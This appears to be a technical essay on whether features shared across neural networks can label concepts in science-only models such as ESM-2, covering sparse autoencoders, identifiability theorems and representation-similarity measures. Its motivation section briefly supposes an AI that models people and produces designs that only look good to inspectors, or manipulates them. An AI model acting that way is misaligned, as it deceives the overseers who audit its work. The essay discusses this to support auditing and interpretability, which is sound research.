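# Features shared across neural networks as a way to label the concepts in models trained only on scientific data

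## What reading a model trained only on scientific data would require

A protein language model is a neural network that learns from the amino-acid sequences of proteins. Its developers hide some of the amino acids in each sequence and train the network to predict them from the rest. ESM-2, a much-studied model of this kind, was trained on no English text, but researchers can still recover a good deal from its internals about how proteins fold and what they do.

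*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) splits the internal activity of a small version of ESM-2 into thousands of separate signals. Signal 939, in the fourth layer, switches on at a single amino acid inside the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. The word "Nudix" appears nowhere in ESM-2, so the name had to come from Swiss-Prot, a database in which human curators record what biologists know about proteins. All but one of the proteins that activated signal 939 most strongly had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a reference to the motif for the remaining protein in a second database, InterPro, so the name fit that protein too, even though Swiss-Prot lacked the annotation.

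ESM-2 is a science-only model, meaning one trained on scientific or technical data (sequences, structures, simulations, measurements) and on no human prose. Auditing such a model means finding out which concepts it uses. For proteins, the auditor can use decades of curated annotation in databases such as Swiss-Prot, but less catalogued subjects may have no equivalent. There, the auditor might get names from a reference model, meaning one that was trained on human text or captioned images and whose concepts people have already named. Separately trained networks often end up with similar internals, and if the similarity went far enough, the auditor could match the science-only model's concepts to those in the reference model and copy the names across.

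### Why train a model without human data

Some AI safety researchers would like advanced systems to know as little as possible about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) bases much of its case for this on making audits more reliable. In its example, an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows nothing about human approval, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence of a good design. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have produced a design that only looks good, and the inspectors can't reliably tell the difference by their own judgement. The paper adds that manipulating people is much easier with a good psychological model of them, so a bug in a system without one should do less damage.

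A later proposal, STEM AI, would put this into practice by training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and using transparency tools to make sure that it considers nothing outside that sandbox. Using those tools is difficult because somebody has to recognise what the model's internal states stand for, and training data that excludes information about people also excludes their vocabulary.

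Keeping human influence out of the data is also hard. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Biologists* that biological datasets contain only what current methods can measure and what researchers have chosen to study.

Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, measured how much information about authors leaks into data on molecules. Using ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured biological effects, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. The top prediction was right 27% of the time, and the top five included the right author 60% of the time, compared with 0.15% for five predictions based on how often each author appears. A second model received only the classifier's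 author predictions and the identity of a target protein. It predicted whether the molecule would act on the protein about as well as a model given the structure (0.652 against 0.656, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

That tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because both scores are low and the author guesses, which the classifier derives from structure, preserve much of that structure. The classifier also learned from author names, which a science-only model would not have. Still, the molecules contain information about their authors, and a network could learn it if it helped with its training task. A model trained only on scientific data may therefore hold information about people.

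### Activations, features and latents

For each amino acid in a sequence, every layer of ESM-2 computes a list of numbers, its activations. The small version has six layers and 320 numbers per position. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the usual assumption is that it does so with a direction in the space of activations. On that assumption the activation vector h for an input x is roughly a weighted sum,

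h(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ + α₂(x)φ₂ + …

where each φ is the direction for one feature and each α measures how strongly that feature is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, ask for more: a structure counts as a feature only if changing it also changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept would suggest. They treat the sum above as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as features that spread over several interacting dimensions.

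The superposition hypothesis explains why reading the 320 numbers one at a time tends to fail. A space of 320 dimensions has room for only 320 directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. According to the hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Simon and Zou's counts fit the hypothesis. At most 46 neurons per layer clearly matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with up to 2,548 of the signals they extracted. Part of that gap arises because they extracted 32 times as many signals as there are neurons. A fairer comparison is the number of different concepts covered, which was 143 for the signals and 15 for the neurons. However, Barez and colleagues caution that neurons can respond to mixtures of concepts even without a shortage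 of dimensions.

Simon and Zou extracted their signals with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z, with 10,240 entries in place of 320, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry of z by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results up to get ĥ, an approximation of h. The list of directions is the dictionary, and one entry in it is a latent. Signal 939 is a latent. Training minimises the loss

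L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

whose first term penalises poor reconstruction and whose second penalises heavy use of latents, with λ setting the rate of exchange between them. Designers usually hold every column of W_dec at length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all its entries in z, lengthen the columns to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. Another design drops the penalty and keeps only the largest k entries of z. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* describes a dictionary of this type for ESMC, a newer protein model with six billion parameters, in which 64 of 16,384 latents are active at each position. Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, h − ĥ, is the residual.

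A latent belongs to somebody's dictionary, whereas a feature belongs to the model, and the two need not line up. In a small dictionary, as Biohub notes, one latent might fire on all metal-binding sites, while a larger dictionary for the same model might have separate latents for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. A latent can even appear where the model has learned nothing. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the scrambled model, they found no latents for the biological concepts in Swiss-Prot but hundreds that tracked individual types of amino acid. Those latents reflect the input. (Usage in the literature is loose, and many papers call latents "features".)

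### How a latent gets a label

A label is a human-readable description of what activates a latent. The basic method is to collect the inputs that activate the latent most strongly and look for what they have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual automated version for text. A language model compares passages that activate the latent strongly with passages that barely do, and writes down the concept that the first group shares. A language model then marks which texts in a set contain that concept. The label's score measures how closely those marks match the latent's real activations.

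Simon and Zou applied the procedure to proteins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions for 1,200 latents, then used them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each one. The median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72. But Claude was given Swiss-Prot's notes on every protein for both tasks, so the words in its descriptions came from that database.

*VASAE* (2026) names dictionary directions in a text model by tying them to the model's own vocabulary during training. The same method could yield little beyond the names of amino acids on ESM-2, a protein model whose vocabulary is mostly amino acids. Cai and colleagues compare learning biology from biological data to deciphering an extinct language, with no living speaker to confirm the grammar.

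The share of a dictionary's latents that get labels depends heavily on the labelling rule. In *RumiFold* (2026), which teaches a language model to fold proteins, a latent had to predict a database concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary could, and 13.7% passed. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) link about 95% of the latents in one ESM-2 layer to some annotation at better than chance, but they warn that beating chance does not measure how well the annotation predicts the latent. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report GPT-5 descriptions of all 16,384 latents, and Biohub produces such descriptions by mapping latents onto known biology from protein databases. None of these methods would label many latents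 in a field without a catalogue of known concepts.

### Four strengths of universality

Universality is the claim that different networks learn the same things. "The same" has at least four possible meanings, and an auditor could conclude more from some than from others.

Similar geometry is the least useful of them. It means that inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Suppose a science-only model sorts its inputs into three groups, each equally far from the other two, and a reference model does the same. The two geometries match perfectly under all six ways of pairing the groups, so the match doesn't show which name belongs to which group. Real geometries are less symmetric, which helps, but a high similarity score averaged over thousands of inputs still doesn't determine what any single direction corresponds to in the other model.

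Two models share a feature when a direction in one responds to the same property as a direction in the other. If a second protein model also had a latent that fired at the same residue of the Nudix box, the match would give the feature's name a basis it now lacks.

Models that share circuits also compute in the same way. A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. In language models, for example, two attention heads (components that move information between positions) can together find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

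The strictest reading is same use, which requires a feature to affect the outputs of both models in the same way. Simon and Zou's experiments with the amino acid glycine show that latents can fire on the same amino acid but affect predictions differently. They tested three latents that fire on glycine in general and three that fire on the glycines at every third position in collagen-like proteins. When they increased a general latent's activation at a single glycine, only the prediction at that position changed. Doing the same with a periodic latent also made glycine more likely at a hidden position three places further on. An auditor who checked only which amino acid each latent fires on might well label all six "glycine". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports numerous latents in language models whose automated labels did not fit their behavior, and argues that a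 concept's label has to fit its functional role as well as its firing.

These readings are not strictly ordered, because two models can carry out the same steps on information they encode differently. Barez and colleagues therefore call convergence of algorithms "weak" universality and convergence of internal representations "strong" universality. They find better support for the weak form, which is a problem for copying labels between models because copying depends on matching representations.

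### The proposal as four premises

Copying labels from a reference model to a science-only model works only if all of the following hold:

1. The science-only model has counterparts of features in the reference model.
2. An auditor can find those counterparts.
3. A label that is true of a feature in the reference model is also true of its counterpart.
4. An auditor can detect what has no counterpart.

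The argument for premise 1 is that both models learn from data about the same world, so if that world divides into natural categories, both should learn them. But the two kinds of data cover the world unevenly. A text model learns about proteins from what people have written about them. Counterparts are therefore most likely for things biologists have already catalogued, like the Nudix box, and least likely for concepts they haven't, which is where an auditor most needs help. Theory about when networks should converge, feature matching, and studies of recurring circuits are all relevant to this premise. Comparisons of whole representations are too, but only at the level of geometry.

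Premise 2 is easy to picture when two models can process the same inputs. One can run both on a million sentences, record when each latent fires, and pair the latents that fire together. One can't use sentences to match latents between ESM-2 and a language model, because ESM-2's vocabulary consists of amino acids. A language model will accept a protein sequence as a string of letters, but may represent it as little more than that. One could instead pair every sequence with a written description of the protein, but this would require the annotations that the proposal was supposed to replace.

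The main evidence on premise 2 comes from feature matching and from dictionaries trained on several models at once, and in each study the degree of overlap between the models' inputs matters. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes the closest working method to the proposal, using models that can all read the same text. The method names the latents of a shared dictionary once, connects each new model to that dictionary with a linear decoder, and trains a second dictionary on whatever the first doesn't cover.

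Two features can match well even when the name of one is wrong for the other, so premise 3 needs its own evidence. For example, a text model's zinc feature might respond to text about zinc, while the matching latent in a protein model responds to the residues that bind a zinc ion. These are related, but "zinc" does not describe both equally well.

*SharedSAE* (2026) shows how easily the two questions can be confused. Its experiments attach an instruction-tuned Llama model to a dictionary built partly on the base version of the same model. The dictionary reconstructs the instruction-tuned model's activations as well as a dedicated one would (a ratio of 1.006), and the paper concludes that the labels carry over. Good reconstruction shows that the existing directions can describe the new activations, but not whether a latent labeled "legal disputes" still fires on legal disputes. The paper also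 lists the tokens that most activate selected latents in each model, which is closer to the test that premise 3 needs.

Probes are directions used to read a property off a model's activations, and steering vectors are directions used to change its behaviour. Experiments that move them between models test premise 3 by checking whether they still work in the new model. Protein models are also useful here because an auditor can copy a label from a matching feature and then check it against what biologists have recorded independently.

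Premise 4 determines whether anyone can trust the resulting list. Every latent has a nearest neighbour in the reference dictionary, even if it is a distant one, so a method that always returns the best match will name every latent, including any that represent something people have never had a word for. As an illustration, suppose premises 1 to 3 each hold for 90% of latents, independently of one another. Then about 73% of latents would get the right name. In a dictionary of 10,240, about 2,800 would get a wrong name, with nothing to distinguish them from the correctly named ones.

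Setting a threshold helps, but a poor match has several possible causes. The reference model may lack the concept, the two dictionaries may have split it into latents differently, or the test inputs may never have triggered it. A dictionary also doesn't capture everything in the model's activations. One of *RumiFold*'s autoencoders left 9% of the variance unexplained on held-out proteins, and a concept represented only in that unexplained part would have no latent to match.

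An audit of a model like STEM AI should focus on these leftover features, since one of them could be an unnamed representation of people. Dictionaries trained on several models can suggest features that the models may not share. The most direct evidence on premise 4 comes from audits in which researchers train a known concept into a model and test whether an auditor who does not know about it can find it.

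## Theory: when different networks should learn the same features

Premise 1 of the proposal is that the science-only model has counterparts of features in the reference model. To support it, we need a reason to expect separately trained networks to converge on the same features. Several theorems provide one, but most of them require both models to make the same predictions about the same inputs, which a protein model and a language model never do.

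### Which differences to ignore

Swap two neurons in a network, along with all their connections, and its list of activations changes while its outputs stay the same. Two training runs can differ in this way and in many others, so anyone who claims that two networks have "the same" representation has to state which differences they are ignoring. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this set of allowed transformations is part of the claim itself. The common choices run from strict to loose:

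| Differences ignored | What equivalent models still share |
|---|---|
| Order and sign of individual activations | How each neuron or latent responds |
| Rotations and reflections | Distances and angles between activation vectors |
| Any invertible linear map | What a linear probe can read off |
| Any invertible function | Which inputs get different activations |

The definitions of sameness further down the table are easier to meet but less informative. Suppose an auditor runs two models on 300 inputs, and each model has 320 activations per input. As long as the 300 activation vectors are linearly independent within each model, some invertible matrix maps one set exactly onto the other, even if the second set is random noise. Using far more inputs than dimensions, and testing the map on inputs not used to fit it, removes the problem. At the strict end of the table, exact distances will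 generally differ between models of different widths. Yao and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess the Platonic representation hypothesis, a broad claim that models are converging, until its proponents say which transformations they allow.

An auditor can copy labels from one model to another only if the models match at a level near the top of the table or the map between them is known. If two models agree up to a linear map, every feature direction in one corresponds to a direction in the other, but the auditor needs the map to tell which one, and fitting it requires shared inputs.

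### Models with the same outputs

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a convergence theorem on which much of the later work builds. It covers models that predict an output y from an input x by

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the activation vector just before the output, g(y) is a learned vector for each possible output, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. GPT-style language models and many image classifiers have this form. Suppose two such models have activations of the same width M and assign the same probability to every output for every input. Then, under one further condition, f′(x) = A f(x) for a single invertible matrix A.

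The proof is short. If the probabilities are equal, so is the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs, y₁ and y₂. Taking the logarithm of that ratio cancels the sum and leaves

(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x)

Each pair of outputs gives one equation like this. If M pairs have linearly independent differences in both models, solving the M equations for f′(x) gives a fixed matrix times f(x). Roeder and colleagues call the linear independence requirement the diversity condition. It takes at least M + 1 possible outputs.

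A language model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand activations can easily meet the diversity condition. The small ESM-2 can't, because it has 320 activations and chooses among only about thirty tokens. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the result that drops this condition and allows models of different widths, but the linear map then relates only the parts of the activations that affect the output probabilities. For ESM-2, those parts span at most about thirty dimensions. The other 290 or so could differ in any way between two models with identical outputs.

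Auditors also tend to look at middle layers, which these theorems don't cover. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to them. If two models have the same outputs, their intermediate activations agree up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection or shift) plus an error, and the bound on that error grows with how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. That distortion is hard to measure in a real network, so the theorem doesn't give a figure for, say, layer four of ESM-2. Nelson and colleagues also compared real models from separate training runs. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the best linear map left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the activation space, compared with 22% when they allowed only reordering.

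The theorems apply to any two models whose outputs agree on the same inputs, even if they were trained on different datasets. But models trained on different data usually make different predictions. A protein model and a language model don't even have the same set of possible outputs, so the equations in the proof can't be written down for them.

### Models with almost the same outputs

Even two models trained on the same data never agree exactly. Standard training amounts to reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, which is the average log-ratio of two sets of probabilities, weighted by the first set. One might hope that two models with a small KL divergence between them would have nearly the same activations, up to a linear map.

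*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have nearly identical output distributions but dissimilar internal activations. It constructs a model whose activations for each class cluster around that class's output vector, and a second model with the same clusters matched to the classes in a different order. As the output vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the same class for each input. They still disagree about the probabilities of very unlikely classes, but those differences add little to the KL divergence. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of the activations (where 1 is perfect) never rose above 0.001.

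Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar reordering in two image classifiers with almost equal test losses. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses, and their linear similarity was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the classifiers had only two-dimensional representations and their predictions were not nearly the same, with a divergence of about 1.1. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were more alike.

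In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that a stricter measure does work. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the model converts them to probabilities, and the logit distance is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logit vectors. Unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. If this distance is small enough, the activations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only when every output has at least some minimum probability τ, and even then the guarantee is loose:

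(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, which makes the multiplier at least 23 million.

The same paper shows that two models can agree on their main predictions while only one of them has a feature that an auditor would want to name. Its "teacher" network classified images of birds and also encoded attributes such as crest colour. "Student" networks trained to match the teacher's probabilities under KL divergence got the bird class right 93% of the time, but a linear probe on their activations identified the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher's activations and 3% for guessing. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the probe reached 72–75%. This was a hard test, since the researchers trained the teacher on the attributes directly and gave the students only its outputs.

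Independently trained models are often more linearly similar than these guarantees imply. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, perhaps the early phase of training, helps produce the similarity.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A linear map between two models' activations pairs up their latents only if the dictionaries are unique. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions for uniqueness. They assume that every data vector is an exact weighted sum of at most k directions from a fixed list of m. No two different combinations of at most k directions may produce the same vector (the spark condition). The data must also include enough examples of every possible set of k directions, and k + 1 examples of each set are enough if the weights are drawn at random. Any list of m directions that reproduces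 the data using at most k at a time must then match the original list, except for the order and scale of its entries.

Together with the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, this gives the best case for matching latents. Suppose one model's activations are h = Dz, where D is the dictionary and z is sparse, and another's are h′ = Ah. Then h′ = (AD)z. The second model has a different dictionary but the same z, so corresponding latents fire on the same inputs, in the same proportions. An auditor could pair them by running both models on the same inputs, without working out A.

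Real dictionaries are far from meeting these conditions. The ESMC dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time, and there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 of them. No dataset will come close to covering all these combinations, though such coverage is sufficient for uniqueness and may not be necessary. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, whereas real autoencoders have some reconstruction error.

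### Concepts that never come apart

Gaps in coverage do the most harm when two concepts always occur together. Suppose a model represents two concepts by orthogonal unit vectors a and b, and an input contains both at strength 1, so that h = a + b. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each concept reconstructs h with two activations of 1, so its L1 penalty, the λ‖z‖₁ term in the loss, is 2λ. An autoencoder with a single latent along the unit vector (a + b)/√2 reconstructs h equally well with one activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. If the concepts never occur apart, the merged latent has a lower penalty on every input that contains them. Training similarly favors merging in autoencoders that keep only the k largest activations, because the merged latent uses one of those k activations instead of two.

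When the concepts sometimes occur separately, the merged latent can no longer reconstruct every input accurately. For an input with only the first concept, h = a, its best reconstruction is (a + b)/2, which has a squared error of 0.5. It also leaves an error when both concepts are present in varying proportions. A dictionary trained on such data needs separate latents for the two concepts, although one with spare capacity might also keep a merged latent for inputs that contain both.

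When two concepts always occur together in a scientific dataset, a model trained on it can learn one latent where a text model learns two. Suppose every protein in a dataset that binds zinc also binds DNA, and vice versa. People often write about zinc binding and DNA binding separately, so a text model could have a latent for each while the protein model had one for the pair.

Matching might not reveal the problem, because the merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the two original directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts two latents from the same model as a match at 0.7 or above. If an auditor mapped both models into one space and used that threshold, the merged latent would match either concept and get only half of its proper label. Training a better autoencoder might not help, because the protein model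 may never have formed two directions. Telling the two concepts apart doesn't improve its predictions on its training data.

### Recovering a plane but not its latents

Uniqueness also fails when many features share a few dimensions, because different combinations can then add up to the same vector. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in generic directions and the other twenty lay in one plane. They generated activations by adding eight features at a time, then trained autoencoders on these activations from different seeds.

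Nearly every run recovered the eighty generic features, with latents closely aligned to the true directions. Latents for the other twenty had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing in another run, and they aligned poorly with the true features. But the plane was much more reproducible. The subspaces that these latents spanned in different runs were clearly more similar than expected by chance. A few directions are enough to describe every point in a plane, so twenty directions allow many sparse descriptions of the same point, and which one an autoencoder learns depends on its seed.

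Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the twenty true directions by adding the reconstruction error back to the unstable latents and clustering the results, so some information about the individual features had survived. The method required knowing in advance how many directions there were. They present the example as one way latents can come to depend on the seed, as some do in real models, and don't claim that it explains every such latent.

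Yao and colleagues mention days of the week, which language models represent around a circle, so no single direction is enough to capture them. A protein model might store the angle of a chemical bond in the same way. An autoencoder's latents could then cover different arcs of the circle in each run, and a label like "about 60 degrees" would describe the autoencoder more than the model. An auditor would do better to match and name the whole plane containing the circle than any latent inside it.

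### The argument from shared causes

The obvious reply to these difficulties is that both models learn about the same world, which is the argument behind premise 1. Both protein sequences and biology papers contain evidence of zinc, so the concept should be of some use to both models.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information, that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict most of what matters about it from its temperature, pressure and volume. If the hypothesis is right, premise 1 should hold for a great many features.

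Wentworth and David Lorell have since proved a precise version. Their theorem concerns a hidden variable behind two observations, such as a protein's sequence and a written description of the protein. The variable must account for everything the two observations have in common, and it must be possible to work it out from either observation alone. Any two variables that meet both conditions carry the same information, so two learners that agree in their predictions about the observations could translate one's variable into the other's. The theorem limits which variables can differ between learners, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will learn such a variable, let alone give it a direction of its own.

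Identifiability theory has a parallel. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where training runs agree, from structural identifiability, where they recover the causes behind the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction. Structural identifiability could connect models trained on different data. If one model's activations are f = Bu, where u stands for the true causes and B is an invertible matrix, and another's are f′ = Cu, then f′ = CB⁻¹f whenever the two models' inputs describe the same object, even if those inputs are entirely different kinds of data.

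The conditions for this are strict. Nelson and colleagues assume that the causes are statistically independent and not normally distributed, that they produce the data through a smooth, reversible function that roughly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs the data perfectly. Independent component analysis, an algorithm that searches for statistically independent directions, can then approximately recover the causes, though not their order or signs.

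They tested the method on OpenPhenom, a model trained on microscope images of cells, where differences between laboratory batches can obscure the biology. They applied it to the model's activations, then predicted whether researchers had disrupted a particular gene, using batches held out from training. For all six genes tested, scores were 0.004 to 0.025 higher than with the same preprocessing without the final rotation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gains are consistent with a cleaner separation of biology from batch effects, but they are small, and nobody knows the true causes behind these images well enough to check whether the method found them.

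Text and protein sequences don't jointly meet the conditions, because one can't reconstruct a protein's sequence from a paragraph about its function, or learn from the sequence who discovered the protein. The reply that appeals to shared causes is therefore strongest for causes that can be inferred from both kinds of data, that vary separately from other causes in both, and that help with both training tasks. Metal binding is a plausible candidate, since it constrains the sequence and biologists often write about it.

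A language model could have a feature for a property that biologists have never noticed, if people had recorded the property's effects without recognising the cause. But an auditor who read the text that activated the feature would find no established word for the property.

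## Comparing whole representations, from language models to models of matter

The theorems do not establish how similar real networks are, especially when their training data differ. Researchers usually measure this by running many inputs through two models and comparing all the activations at once, without first splitting them into features. Much of the evidence on whether science-only models resemble one another comes from such comparisons.

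### How the scores work

A network's activations for an input are a point in a space, and inputs with similar activations lie close together. The simplest score for comparing two models, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, depends only on which inputs are close together in each model. For each input, researchers list the ten nearest neighbours in model A and in model B. If three inputs appear on both lists, that input scores 0.3, and the models' overall score is the average over all inputs. With k neighbours and n inputs, unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. The models can have different widths and even take different kinds of input, as long as the researchers know which items correspond, such as a photograph and its caption.

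Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how similar the inputs are. For each model, one makes a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs, centres it so that its rows and columns average zero, and measures how well the two tables K and L match:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) applies the CKA calculation only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. Researchers call CKA a global measure and the other two local.

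### The Platonic hypothesis and chance similarity

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their objective, data or type of input. Their best-known evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that the more capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which items they represented as neighbours. If the hypothesis held in full, the representations of a science-only model and a reference model would converge on the same geometry as both models became more capable.

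Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Width can raise the score because CKA's chance level rises with the number of activations relative to the number of inputs. For two unrelated sets of 1,024 random vectors, each with 1,024 independent entries, the expected CKA is about 0.5. Depth can also raise the score because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models offer more chances of a high score by luck.

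Their correction is to shuffle which caption goes with which image and recompute the score, many times over. This gives the range of scores that mismatched items produce. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated version of a score s is

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the score for each shuffle must also be the highest over all pairs.

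Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations matched in which items were close but not in how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

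You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that CKA, unlike neighbour overlap, covers longer distances and uses the distances themselves. To separate these two differences, they built a global measure that leaves out the distances. For each model they connected all the items by the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This score still generally rose with model size after calibration. They then reduced the credit for a shared link or neighbour when its distance differed between the models. With a penalty that removed about 60% of the credit for a 10% mismatch, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Some fall was inevitable, but the trend with model size also flattened as the penalty grew. They conclude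 that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, are more sceptical. They found that about 88% of the links shared by two trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new global measure mostly captures the same thing as the local one. They also doubt that calibration has ruled out global convergence. When the score is the maximum over all layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, and it can rise with model size faster than the score does. In the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. But the LLaMA result is based on three model sizes, and in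 another family a different way of normalising the activations reversed the trend. CKA is weak evidence for or against global convergence as long as its trends depend on such choices.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Neighbour overlap holds up better, but its meaning depends on the size of the pool the neighbours are drawn from. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very similar to the item itself. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the pool to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

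That is still far above chance, and some fall is expected, because matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test. But pairs of models that took the same type of input kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. The overlap between vision and language models was also stable when the comparison always covered the nearest 1% of the pool. So the two kinds of model form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, the vision model's nearest match for a photograph of a car in a large pool is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

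Stronger language models also no longer agreed better with DINOv2 when the comparison used ten neighbours in a pool of a million. Even with the original 1,024 items, recent language models fell below the trend of agreement rising with capability when Koepke and colleagues measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

To test whether short captions leave out what a vision model can see, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100–250 words. Agreement then reached 83–92% of the level between vision models when measured by CKA, which a few broad directions of variation dominate, but only 51–58% when measured by ranking all the pairwise distances. Other researchers have translated between embedding spaces without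 paired data, or linked separately trained image-and-text models by a rotation, but Koepke and colleagues argue that such results come from restricted settings.

Broad labels are therefore safer for an auditor than narrow ones. A reference model might help identify a region of a science-only model that represents, say, metal-binding proteins, but models trained on different kinds of data agree least on the finer distinctions within that region.

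### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of scientific models. Of its 59 models, 34 are interatomic potentials, which take the positions of atoms and predict the energy of the arrangement and the forces on each atom. The others include models of molecules, models of proteins such as ESM-2, and three language models. The total slightly overstates the number of distinct models, because it includes a random baseline and counts each language model three times, once for each way of prompting it.

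Edamadaka and colleagues ran the models on datasets of small molecules, larger molecules, crystalline materials and proteins, with 50,000 structures from each of the molecule and material datasets. They took activations from the last hidden layer and, where a model had separate activations for each atom, averaged them over the structure. They used four measures:

- CKNNA with 25 neighbours, the main one.
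- Distance correlation, a global measure that compares all pairwise distances.
- Intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe a model's activations.
- Information imbalance, which tests how well the nearest neighbours in one model predict closeness in another. It has a separate value for each direction, so it can reveal that one model contains the other's information but not the reverse.

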